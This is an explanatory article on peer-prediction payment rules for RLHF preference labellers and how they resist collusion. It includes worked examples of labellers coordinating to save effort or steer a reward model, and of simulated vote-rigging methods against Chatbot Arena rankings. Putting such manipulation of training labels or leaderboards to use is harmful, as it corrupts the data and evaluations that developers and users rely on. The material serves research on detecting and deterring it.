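# Peer-prediction scoring to deter collusion among human preference labellers

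## Preference labels and the problem of checking them

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for judgements that nobody can check against an answer key. Each rule scores a person's report by comparing it with other people's reports. Economists developed an early version for product reviews and referee reports. People who train AI systems have the same difficulty with preference labels. Each label records which of two AI responses a paid worker (a labeller) judged better. Once a labeller's pay depends on other labellers' reports, the group may earn more by coordinating their reports than by reading the responses. Whether peer prediction discourages or rewards this coordination depends on the rule and on what the labellers know.

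### From one choice to a reward model

A labeller reads a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax form, and two responses to it, then picks one. Training a model on such choices is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These comparisons are the typical data for RLHF, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026); where labellers rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use people's choices because nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from a response.

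The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives any response a numerical score, to a large pile of choices. Most developers link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) writes it as

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y$. If one response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the formula puts that probability at 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the gap counts. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the labels in the pile look as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of its probability, so with a gap of 1 a label for the higher-scored response costs 0.31 and a label for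 the lower-scored one costs 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

Bad labels can shrink the gap that such a fit finds between two responses. Suppose careful labellers would choose the better response 73% of the time, but a fifth of the labels come from people who always click the first response shown. Because the software shuffles the order, their clicks split evenly between the two responses. The better response's share drops to 68%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.78. If that fifth instead always click the longer response, and the longer response is the worse one on this prompt, the share drops to 58% and the gap to 0.34. Developers then train the language model to raise its score under the reward model, so a bias toward longer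 responses in the labels ends up in what the model learns to produce.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Preference data cannot be checked the way arithmetic answers can. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgements made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, on which two reasonable labellers may disagree. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) likewise describe comparison data as typically subjective and not directly verifiable.

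Sometimes there is a correct answer but the labeller can't see it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. In other cases there may be no settled preference to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labellers often construct an answer on the spot from whatever the context suggests. When they removed highly inconsistent labellers from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that the "correct" answer can depend on who is in the pool, though it doesn't show which verdict was right.

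One way out is for the buyer to supply the answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI screened labellers for InstructGPT, a language model that it fine-tuned on human feedback. Agreement with the researchers below 75% counted against a candidate. This makes sense if the labellers' job is to extend the researchers' own taste, and it costs researcher time for every comparison in the test. (Gold items, comparisons whose right answer the buyer already knows and mixes in with the rest, rely on the same trick.)

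For everything else, the common substitute is the majority vote. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small check in which three people compared the same 150 pairs of responses, each with one response from a model before a round of training and one from after it. One person favoured the trained model on 82 pairs, another on 68, and the majority vote favoured it on 76. With only the three opinions to go on, no one could tell which of those two people had read more carefully.

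The result of the vote also doesn't show how close it was. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predict similar score gaps whether labellers agree or disagree, even when trained on every individual label. Still, *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, says that agreement statistics and gold items are often more practical in RLHF work than theoretically better schemes. That is a fair point about monitoring labellers, but whether to pay them for agreement is a separate question.

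### Paying for agreement

Suppose a buyer gives two labellers, Ana and Ben, the same comparisons and pays each ten cents whenever their answers match. Both always answer "first", either because they agreed to or because each guessed that the other would do the easy thing. Every answer matches, so both earn the maximum. Two honest labellers would earn less, since they would sometimes disagree.

The buyer has learned nothing about the responses, because Ana and Ben would have sent the same labels if the responses had been swapped or blank. Chen and colleagues call this kind of strategy uninformed, meaning that the distribution of reports is the same whatever the person saw. The buyer can't tell from a high agreement rate alone whether labellers are doing this, because Ana and Ben agree perfectly.

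Paying labellers simply for agreeing also goes wrong when nobody coordinates. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, gives the example of a picture-labelling game. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Players end up guessing what most people will say. A labeller who spots a subtle error in a fluent response has the same incentive if she expects her peers to miss it. Lehmann adds that a buyer should score reports against the truth alone when it is available.

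### Paying for what a report implies about a peer

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004 working paper, published in *Management Science* in 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the rule that gave peer prediction its name. They noticed that a person's own experience changes what she should expect of others. If Ana reads two responses and finds the second one better, she should think it somewhat more likely than before that Ben will too, even if she still expects him to say "first". A buyer can reward her for that shift in expectation instead of for matching Ben's answer.

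Their numerical example concerns products, but it also applies to labels. Suppose the buyer is comparing a new model with an old one and always shows the new model's response first. This is poor practice, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow. On half of the comparisons the new model has clearly improved, and a careful reader prefers its response 85% of the time. On the other half a careful reader prefers it 45% of the time. Nobody knows in advance which kind of comparison they have. The buyer and all the labellers start from these same figures, a shared belief called a common prior. Ana then reads the two responses and forms an honest judgement, for instance that the second is better. This judgement is called her private signal because the buyer and Ben don't see it, and it is what the buyer wants to pay for.

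Before anyone reads the responses, there is a 65% chance that Ben will prefer the first. That chance rises to 71% if Ana's signal is "first" and falls to 54% if it is "second". Because 54% is still more than half, plain agreement pay gives Ana a reason to report "first" even when she concludes that the second response is better.

The repair needs a proper scoring rule, which pays for forecasts in a way that gives a forecaster her best expected score when she states what she really believes. One such rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a score of −0.61 if she announces 70% and a worse score, −0.76, if she announces 90%. Miller and colleagues describe two other rules with the same property, the quadratic and the spherical, and caution that logarithmic penalties grow without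 limit as probabilities approach zero. A labeller with little money may be unable to pay such penalties.

Their rule puts the pieces together in this order:

1. Ana reports "first" or "second".
2. The buyer uses the common prior to turn her report into a forecast of Ben's report: 71% "first" if she said "first", 54% if she said "second".
3. Ben reports, without having seen Ana's answer.
4. The buyer scores the forecast against Ben's report with a proper scoring rule and pays Ana accordingly.

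If Ana's signal is "second" and Ben is honest, reporting "second" earns her an expected −0.69 and reporting "first" earns −0.75. Honest reporting therefore earns slightly more, even though Ben is still more likely to report "first". Ana doesn't have to do the arithmetic, as long as she trusts the buyer to do it properly.

That calculation assumed Ben was honest, which makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no one would gain by being the only person to change what they do. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because a lone driver who switched to the left would do badly, but driving on the left is an equilibrium too. Similarly, a truthful equilibrium can exist alongside untruthful ones, and the proof doesn't show which one people will end up in or which pays best.

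Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that equilibria in which everyone gives the same fixed answer may exist, and that honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium. The example above shows both problems. Here are the averages when Ana and Ben follow the same plan:

| What both labellers do | Chance that their answers match | Average logarithmic score |
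|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 62.5% | −0.63 |
| Always answer "first" | 100% | −0.34 |
| Always answer "second" | 100% | −0.77 |

Under the logarithmic rule, always answering "first" and always answering "second" are both equilibria. The rule improves on paying for simple agreement because always answering "second" now earns less than honesty. But always answering "first" earns much more than honesty, and it is also the more obvious choice. For questions with two possible answers, Kong and colleagues showed that a careful choice of scoring rule and a slight change to the method can make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium, although the buyer must still know the prior.

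Larger payments don't solve this. Miller and colleagues let the buyer multiply all scores by a constant to make reading worth the effort, and add another constant so that nobody owes money. In the same example with an honest peer, a labeller who skips the reading does best to answer "first" and averages −0.656, while one who reads and reports honestly averages −0.632. Reading therefore gains her 0.024 of a point. If she values the effort of reading at ten cents, the buyer has to pay more than about $4.15 a point. At that rate, two labellers who always answer "first" each earn about $1.21 more per comparison than an honest pair, and they also avoid the effort of reading.

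To deter collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each person's peer at random after the reports are in, and sending suspicious patterns to an outside expert. Random matching should make it harder for two friends in a large pool to collude, but it does little against a habit that the whole pool shares.

According to Chen and colleagues, the 2005 rule also requires full knowledge of the prior. Miller and colleagues would estimate it from past ratings, which seems reasonable for a restaurant with hundreds of reviews but much less so for two responses a model has just written. Other designs try to do without the prior. The best known, the Bayesian Truth Serum (Prelec, 2004, *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*), favours answers that prove more common than the group predicted.

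A buyer considering any of these rules has to decide which kind of coordination to guard against. Two friends might compare notes, or a pool of strangers might all fall into clicking "first", and a defence against one may do nothing about the other. The buyer also has to choose a score, which depends partly on whether they have a trustworthy prior, forecasts from the labellers, or many comparisons per person.

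Labellers can get a hint about each other's reports that the buyer's forecast leaves out, by glancing at which response is longer or by asking a chatbot to choose one. Miller and colleagues worried about a similar case, in which an economist on a mixed review panel can sense how the computer scientists will vote and may shift her own report to match.

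## Identifying which kind of coordinated labelling is the threat

Ana and Ben, who both click "first" on everything, want the pay and don't care what the buyer does with their labels. Another labeller might want the trained model to lean toward her politics or recommend her employer's products, and might recruit others to help. Either group would be a coalition, meaning labellers who coordinate their reports, openly or tacitly.

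### Pay or influence

Labellers who coordinate to save effort choose whichever answer is easiest to agree on. Their labels are poor on every topic, and they would have a reason to stop if honest work paid better. A labeller who coordinates to gain influence has to read the responses, or at least recognise the ones she wants to promote. She may be among the most careful readers in the pool, and she can answer honestly on everything except her chosen topic.

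Gold items, which are comparisons with answers the buyer already knows, will usually fail to catch a labeller who reverses her honest judgement on only one topic. Suppose honest labellers match the known answers 85% of the time, and her topic comes up in one comparison in twenty. Her match rate falls to 81.5%. Over 40 gold items, luck alone typically moves an honest labeller's rate by five or six points in either direction, so the buyer wouldn't notice the drop. Gold items on her topic would expose her quickly, because she would match only 15% of them. But the buyer would have to guess the topic first. A bonus for honesty would also have to exceed the value she places on the influence, which could be much more than a few cents per comparison.

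### How the answers come to match

An explicit agreement needs a plan that everyone can follow, and copying needs a way to see a colleague's answers during the work. Using the same chatbot needs neither. Labellers can paste the two responses into one popular chatbot and submit its choice without conspiring or even having heard of each other. The labels may even be decent if the chatbot is good, but the buyer paid for several people's judgements and received one chatbot's output several times.

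These habits leave different traces, and most of the traces have an innocent explanation too:

| Pattern | What the buyer would see | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a fixed answer | The label stays on the same side when the buyer repeats a pair in reverse order | The responses are so close that position tips the choice |
| Agreement on a visible cue, such as length | The longer response keeps winning after the reversal, even when it is padded or wrong | Honest readers often like more detail |
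| Copying | Two people share odd mistakes, and one regularly submits just after the other | They share a background that the rest of the pool lacks |
| Same chatbot | Strangers answer fast, agree closely and make the chatbot's mistakes | The batch was easy |
| Steering on one topic | Normal results overall, with a lopsided split on a narrow set of prompts | The labellers sincerely hold a minority view |

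The share of the pool that takes part also matters. If everyone does, the buyer has no honest labels for comparison. If only a few do, the pool's average match rate barely changes. In Ana and Ben's example, two honest labellers match 62.5% of the time. With the same figures, if ten of 100 labellers always answer "first", the average match rate across all pairs rises only to 63.3%.

The buyer would do better to check each pair of labellers separately. Two honest labellers with 20 comparisons in common would match on all of them about once in 12,000 tries. The pool contains 4,950 pairs, and the 45 pairs inside the coalition match every time, which is hard to explain by chance. The same check would catch ten people working from a shared list of random answers, even though each person's record looks balanced. It works only if labellers have enough comparisons in common, and a coalition can make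 it less effective by occasionally disagreeing on purpose.

### What researchers have seen crowdworkers do

The best-documented of these habits is the use of chatbots. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly from language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers to write free-text answers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers were missing some cases.

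The survey also collected the signs that gave workers away. Of the 44 researchers, 28 mentioned unusually fast completion and 28 an AI-like writing style. Fourteen had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar, which is the closest the survey comes to evidence of tacit coordination. Nine had the simplest evidence, workers who told them. Only five used automated detectors, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection isn't yet feasible for this kind of data. They also cite two earlier estimates of how common the habit is. One put the share of crowdworkers who rely on language models for writing at 30–40%. In the other, 34% of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies, admitted using them for open-ended questions. (Nine of the survey's own respondents said that they had used AI to fill in parts of it.)

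All of this concerns written answers, but a preference label is a click. A click has no writing style, so a buyer of labels loses half of the usual warning signs and has to rely on speed and similarity. Labellers could also use chatbots more or less often than people who write answers. Clicking takes less work than writing, so a chatbot saves less effort, but an honest click may require reading two long responses first. Precautions carry over only in part. About a third of the researchers who took precautions had disabled copy and paste, which a labeller can get around with a screenshot.

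### Simulated vote rigging on chatbot leaderboards

The evidence on influence-seeking comes mostly from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the names. It ranks all the models by fitting the votes to the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models. The voters are volunteers, but companies advertise their models' ranks, so some people have a motive to cheat.

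To promote one model on a voting-based leaderboard, a cheat first has to find out which responses it wrote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that this is easy. The researchers sent the same prompts to 22 models many times and trained a simple classifier on the words in the responses. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier identified a given model with more than 95% accuracy. They then used past voting data to simulate an attacker who votes for the target model whenever it appears and otherwise abstains. Moving one model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 interactions, because the leaderboard pairs models more or less at random and most pairings don't include the target.

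Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that votes on pairings that don't include the target model can still shift its rank, because the ranking formula fits all the scores together. In one demonstration, about 27,000 ordinary new votes moved a model up one place, while rigged voting raised it by 15. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simplified the method to a rule that anyone could follow, which is to vote for the target if it appears and otherwise for the weaker model. That rule lifted some models by 15 places. A slower method, which recalculates the ranking before each vote, lifted some by 20.

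| Simulation | Votes cast by the attacker | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 3,127, within 206,000 interactions | 5th to 1st |
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 381, within 24,000 interactions | 129th to 125th |
| Min and colleagues | Hundreds, added to about 1.7 million | At least one place |
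| Fleisig and colleagues | Under 2,000, added to about 100,000 | 2–3 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Up to 10,000, added to about 100,000 | Up to 20 places |

These are all simulations on stored votes, so none had to get past the site's live defences. In the 2025 paper on mitigation, Chatbot Arena stated that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings, though some may have gone unnoticed. The incentive to manipulate them may have grown since then. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post by the bot-detection company Castle, describes a contract on the betting site Polymarket that pays out according to which company tops Arena's text leaderboard at noon on December 31, 2026. Someone holding that contract could profit from rigged votes without working for any AI company. The post doesn't report that anyone has tried.

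A buyer of labels shouldn't apply these vote counts to a reward model. When the leaders are nearly tied, very few votes can change the ranking, even if nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, that meant two votes out of 57,477, both recording losses by the leader to models ranked in the forties. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, it took 92 votes out of 3,355, or 2.74%. A reward model depends on the size of the gaps between responses, and in the earlier example, shrinking a gap from 1 to 0.34 took a fifth of all the labels.

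The work on detection is more useful to a buyer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a test that measures how likely a user's votes would be if she shared the tastes of past voters. It catches an attacker who favours the target model and otherwise votes at random, but misses one who otherwise follows the public ranking, because his other votes look normal. Paid labellers may have no ranking to follow, but they can hide in the same way by labelling honestly outside the topic they collude on. An attacker who always votes for the weaker model gains rank faster and should be easier to catch, since most of those votes go against the majority.

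These works establish that crowdworkers use chatbots when paid to write and that a determined group could change a leaderboard's rankings, but none documents a ring of paid preference labellers. A buyer worried about such a ring has to reason from those two facts and the incentives.

### One labeller who wants to steer the model

A labeller doesn't need a group to have a reason to lie. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who care only about how the trained model behaves. Each of $k$ labellers judges responses by a weighted list of features:

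$$r_i(x,y) = \langle \theta_i, \phi(x,y) \rangle$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ lists how strongly response $y$ to prompt $x$ shows each feature, $\theta_i$ lists the weights that labeller $i$ puts on those features, and the angle brackets denote the sum of each feature times its weight. Everyone labels $n$ fixed comparisons. An honest labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with her true weights, and a strategic labeller chooses as if she had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can expect to get a model she likes better by labelling strategically, whatever the others report.

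Their smallest example shows what there is to gain. With names added for the features, response style A scores 0.5 on both conciseness and warmth, while style B scores 0.75 on conciseness and 0 on warmth. Carla cares only about conciseness and Dev only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Style A is worth 0.5 to each of them, a total of 1, while style B is worth 0.75 to Carla and nothing to Dev. A method that maximises the total therefore trains the model toward A.

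Now Carla labels as if she disliked warmth, with a weight of −1. A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.75 by her reported weights, so the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the model learns style B. Carla's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Dev's falls from 0.5 to 0. In direct comparisons of the two styles, she would choose B 68% of the time instead of the 56% expected if she were honest. The lie would be hard to detect from her labels, because someone with a firm preference for short answers could produce similar ones.

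The damage can be far greater under Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that estimates the labellers' combined preferences, with a cautious allowance for error, and trains a model toward them. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the result "almost arbitrarily bad". In their example, most labellers mildly prefer one kind of response. The remaining labeller pretends to feel strongly about a feature that nobody cares about, including her, but that happens to come with the response she slightly prefers. Her exaggerated weight outweighs everyone else's, and the trained model ends up almost worthless to the group. The example requires a lopsided group and a method that lets one person's weights count for so much. It doesn't cover the ordinary practice of pooling everyone's labels, where one person supplies a small share of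 them.

A strategyproof method would remove the incentive to lie, but in the worst case any such method gives the group at most $1/k$ of the benefit that the best model would give it, where $k$ is the number of labellers. With 50 labellers that is 2%. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always pick one fixed voter's favourite or consider only two options. If the rule always picks Carla's favourite response, it might pick one that is worthless to the other 49 labellers, even though her second choice would have suited her almost as well and the others perfectly.

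This bound is for the worst case over all possible preferences and responses, and Kleine Buening and colleagues escape it by adding assumptions. Their method works in three steps:

1. It estimates each labeller's weights separately, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature it takes the median of the labellers' weights in place of the average.
3. It picks the model that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

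The median protects against exaggeration. Suppose five labellers put weights of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 on warmth. Both the average and the median are 0.3, so the model should be warm. If the first labeller claims −9, the average drops to −1.46 and the model turns cold. The median stays at 0.3 because her weight was already below it.

If the method knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be every labeller's best choice. But it must estimate them from a limited number of comparisons, which leaves a small gain from lying. The bound on that gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels per person, so four times as many labels halve it. The bound's constant factor depends on how well each person's comparisons cover the ways the model could behave. With enough labellers and enough labels from each, the resulting model also approaches the best one for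 the group.

The assumptions are demanding. Besides the weighted lists, the theory requires that training can adjust each feature independently, for instance by making responses warmer without making them longer, but real features tend to change together. The guarantee also covers only one person deviating alone. If the first labeller in the warmth example persuades the second and third to claim −9 as well, the median becomes −9. A coalition of more than half the labellers can set the median to any value, and a smaller one can still move it if the other opinions are spread out.

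### Changing how labels count or what they earn

Labellers can also lose influence gradually. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast their method with an online scheme by Hao and Duan, in which labellers give feedback in rounds and the buyer combines it as a weighted average. The scheme tries to identify the most accurate labeller over time and shifts the weights accordingly. It assumes that labellers want to sway the estimate of what people prefer, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that they want to sway the final model. Looking for the most accurate labeller makes sense when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a piece of code will run, but it is less clear why one labeller should count for more when they differ only in taste.

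The median rule and the reweighting scheme change how the buyer combines labels, which works on people who want influence because it limits how much each labeller has. Neither method gives Ana and Ben a reason to read, since they earn the same whether their labels count fully or not at all. Peer prediction changes what each label earns and leaves the combining rule as it is. It can change Ana and Ben's behaviour through their pay, but a labeller who wants influence will weigh a lower payment against what a changed model is worth to her.

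Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer to avoid payments, which they call often impractical in real applications. That objection is weaker when the buyer already pays for every label and only has to decide on what basis. The two approaches can also be combined, with a peer-prediction score setting the pay and a median limiting the damage from anyone who still labels dishonestly. But the median rule needs enough labels from each person to estimate their weights separately, which is difficult when a labeller stays for only a few dozen comparisons.

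## Scoring one comparison by how surprising its popularity is

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's rule requires the buyer to know in advance how labellers expect one another to answer. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) lets the buyer ask the labellers instead, so the buyer can score a single comparison between two responses that no one has labelled before.

### The two questions and the two scores

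Each labeller reads responses A and B, says which is better, and forecasts what percentage of labellers will choose each one. When all $n$ labellers have answered, the buyer takes these steps:

1. Find the actual share $\bar{x}_k$, the fraction of labellers who chose answer $k$ (here A or B).
2. Find the predicted share $\bar{y}_k$, the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for that answer. This means multiplying the $n$ forecasts together and taking the $n$th root.
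3. Give everyone who chose $k$ the same surprise score, which depends on how the actual share compares with the predicted one.
4. Give each labeller $r$ a prediction score, which depends on how close her forecast $y^r$ came to the actual shares.
5. Add the two, with a weight $\alpha$ on the prediction score.

In symbols, a labeller who chose answer $k$ receives

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}}_{\text{surprise score}} + \alpha \underbrace{\sum_{j} \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y^r_j}{\bar{x}_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

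where the sum runs over both answers. The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The surprise score is positive when an answer turns out more common than the group predicted. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, which uses BTS to divide a reward among teammates who rate one another, give the example of an answer that half the group chooses. If the predicted share was 25%, the answer scores +0.69. If it was 75%, the same answer with the same popularity scores −0.41.

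Suppose a buyer has 100 labellers and comparisons come in two equally common kinds. On one kind, 70% of careful readers prefer A, and on the other, 30% do. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows which kind is on the screen. Ana reads both responses and prefers A. Readers who prefer A are more common on the 70% kind, so she now thinks there is a 70% chance that she is looking at that kind. Her forecast of the share who prefer A is $0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 58\%$. By the same reasoning, a labeller who prefers B forecasts that 42% prefer A.

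If the comparison is in fact of the 70% kind and everyone is honest, the scores come out like this:

| | 70 labellers who chose A | 30 labellers who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of their answer | 70% | 30% |
| Predicted share of their answer | 52.6% | 46.3% |
| Surprise score | +0.285 | −0.433 |
| Prediction score | −0.031 | −0.160 |
| Total with $\alpha = 1$ | +0.254 | −0.593 |

(The predicted shares are geometric means, which generally don't add up to 100%.) On the 30% kind the columns swap, so B scores +0.285 and A scores −0.433.

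With $\alpha = 1$, the 70 labellers together gain 17.8 points and the other 30 lose 17.8. The scores sum to zero for any set of reports, honest or not, as Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) note in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, which uses BTS to train a language model to stop deferring to its users. This happens because the logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the labellers' log forecasts, so the average prediction score contains the same terms as the average surprise score with the signs reversed. A buyer who sets $\alpha = 1$ therefore knows the total payment before anyone answers.

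### Why an honest answer earns more

If everyone else is honest, Ana's expected surprise score is $0.7 \times 0.285 - 0.3 \times 0.433 = +0.069$ for answering A and $-0.7 \times 0.433 + 0.3 \times 0.285 = -0.218$ for answering B. She therefore does better by reporting what she thinks. The same is true of a labeller who prefers B, whose expected scores mirror hers.

People who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. Ana expects 58% of the pool to choose A, as she does, while anyone who prefers B expects only 42% to choose it. The predicted share averages forecasts from both camps, so she expects it to be about 51%, which is below her own estimate. Labellers who prefer B likewise expect the pool to underestimate B's share, and the actual count shows which camp was right.

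Carvalho and Larson connect this to the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how much others agree with us. The rule doesn't depend on that bias, though, because Ana's 58% is a correct calculation from her evidence, which includes her own judgement.

A short piece of algebra shows that the argument holds for any number of answers. Write $w$ for the true split of honest opinion in a very large pool, $w_k$ for the share of it that goes to answer $k$, and $p(k \mid j)$ for the forecast of answer $k$ by a peer who prefers $j$. If judgements are independent once the split is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

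$$\frac{w_k}{p(k \mid j)} = \frac{p(w \mid j, k)}{p(w \mid j)}$$

The left-hand side is the actual share divided by one peer's forecast, and the surprise score is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over all peers. On the right, the denominator is the probability that the peer gives to the true split, and the numerator is the probability that someone who knew both the peer's judgement and Ana's would give it. For example, suppose the peer prefers B and the comparison is of the 70% kind. The peer gives that kind a probability of 30%, while someone who knew of one judgement for A and one for B would give it 50%. The ratio is 1.67, which equals the actual share of 70% divided by the peer's forecast of 42%.

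When Ana answers A, she is in effect submitting a forecast of how the whole pool splits, and BTS pays her by the logarithm of the probability that forecast gave to the actual split. The logarithmic rule is proper, so she expects to earn the most by submitting the forecast she believes, which is the one her honest answer implies. BTS uses the labellers' own forecasts for the figures that the buyer in Miller and colleagues' method had to take from the common prior.

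Ana earns 0.287 more on average by being honest. On any one comparison, though, she gains 0.285 or loses 0.433 for reasons she can't control, and a careful labeller in the minority loses points just as a careless one does.

### What the group earns by being informative

Many rules make honesty an equilibrium but pay more for collusion, so a buyer also wants to know how much the whole group could earn by not answering honestly. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) answer this in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. They show that when everyone is honest, the average surprise score is the information that one labeller's answer carries about the pool's true split, beyond what a peer's answer already reveals. They write this as $I(W; \Psi_i \mid \Psi_j)$, where $W$ is the split and $\Psi_i$ and $\Psi_j$ are two labellers' judgements.

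Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. For a choice between two answers with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the usual measure of uncertainty is

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Someone who knows only a peer's judgement can predict Ana's answer with 58% confidence, which leaves an uncertainty of $H(0.58) = 0.680$. Someone who knows the true split can predict it with 70% confidence, which leaves $H(0.7) = 0.611$. The difference is 0.069, which is what Ana expected to earn.

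The argument then relies mostly on a theorem called the data processing inequality, which states that nobody can make a signal more informative by altering it without looking at anything new. Suppose every labeller reverses one answer in five at random, and everyone knows this and forecasts accordingly. The reported shares are now 62% and 38%, forecasts move to 54.8% and 45.2%, and the average surprise score drops from 0.069 to 0.024. If every labeller always answers A and forecasts 100%, the score drops to zero because A is exactly as popular as forecast.

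Under Miller and colleagues' rule, always answering "first" paid better than honesty because the buyer's forecasts stayed the same whatever the labellers did. In BTS, as Kong and Schoenebeck explain, the forecasts come from the labellers and change along with their plan. When the pool is large, a labeller's forecast affects only their own prediction score, so forecasts are accurate in any equilibrium. Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem therefore covers equilibria, but not labellers who also agree to falsify their forecasts. That case calls for a test of coalition strategies.

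An honest pool's total score also depends on the weight $\alpha$. The average prediction score is always the negative of the average surprise score, so an honest pool averages $(1-\alpha) \times 0.069$ in total. With $\alpha = 1$ that is zero, the same as a pool that always answers A. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the honest pool averages 0.035 and the always-A pool still averages zero. A buyer who wants honesty to be the group's best-paid equilibrium should therefore set $\alpha$ below 1, although the total bill is then no longer fixed. $\alpha$ also has to stay above zero, or labellers have no reason to forecast with care. (Kong and Schoenebeck attach the weight to the surprise score, so in their version it has to exceed 1.)

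Replacing the logarithm with any other function that is convex in the ratio of predicted to actual share keeps the group-level result, but honesty may then stop being the best choice for each individual.

If all labellers report the opposite of what they think and forecast accordingly, they earn as much as honest labellers would, because their answers carry just as much information. No scoring rule can prevent this if the buyer knows nothing about the prior. A pool that mostly prefers A and reverses its answers sends the same reports as an honest pool that mostly prefers B, so any rule must pay both the same. Kong and Schoenebeck consider such swapping unnatural and risky, and it saves no effort. It would also train a reward model to favour the responses labellers like less, but a handful of gold items should expose it, since the labellers would get nearly all of them wrong.

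### Where the guarantee runs out

The analysis so far assumes that labellers share the same prior beliefs. Suppose Ana has labelled hundreds of similar pairs and thinks that only 20% of them are of the 70% kind. Her own preference for A raises her estimate for this pair to 37%. She now expects a score of −0.169 for answering A and +0.020 for answering B, so she expects to score higher by lying even though everyone else is honest. According to Lehmann, public datasets show that people often hold very different priors about the same question. BTS at least makes this problem detectable, because people who share a prior and give the same answer should also give the same forecast. In the example, everyone who chose A should forecast 58%, so forecasts ranging from 30% to 90% would suggest that their priors differ. Lehmann adds that no study has reported making this check, which is surprising because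 it takes little effort.

The algebra also assumes that judgements are independent once the true split is fixed. If several labellers rely on the same cue, such as response length, this assumption fails, and they can all gain by lying.

The score also gives labellers less reason to read when they already know roughly how the pool will divide. Kong and Schoenebeck's analysis of BTS assumes that labellers have already formed their judgements without effort, but a buyer is paying people to read. If the 70% kind of comparison makes up 95% of the total, the honest average falls from 0.069 to 0.015. Someone who answers A without reading loses 0.074 on average in the original example and only 0.013 here. Reading is therefore worth 0.144 of a point in the original example and 0.028 here, so the buyer has to pay five times as much per point to cover the same effort on an easy batch, where everybody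 can guess the popular answer.

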